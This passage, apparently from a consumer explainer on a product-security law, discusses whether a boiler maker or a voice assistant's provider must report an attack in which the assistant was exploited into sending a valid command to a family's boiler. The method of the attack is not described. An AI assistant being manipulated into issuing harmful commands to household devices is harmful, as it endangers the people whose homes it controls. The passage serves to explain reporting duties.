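It may also be unclear who has to report. In the family's case, the boiler carried out a valid command, and the weakness was in the assistant. If the assistant came with a smart speaker and runs on the speaker maker's servers, the Act probably treats those servers as part of the product. An assistant that exists only as a website is more likely to fall outside the Act. The family should send its evidence to both the boiler maker and the assistant's provider, so that whichever has to report the attack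 knows about it.
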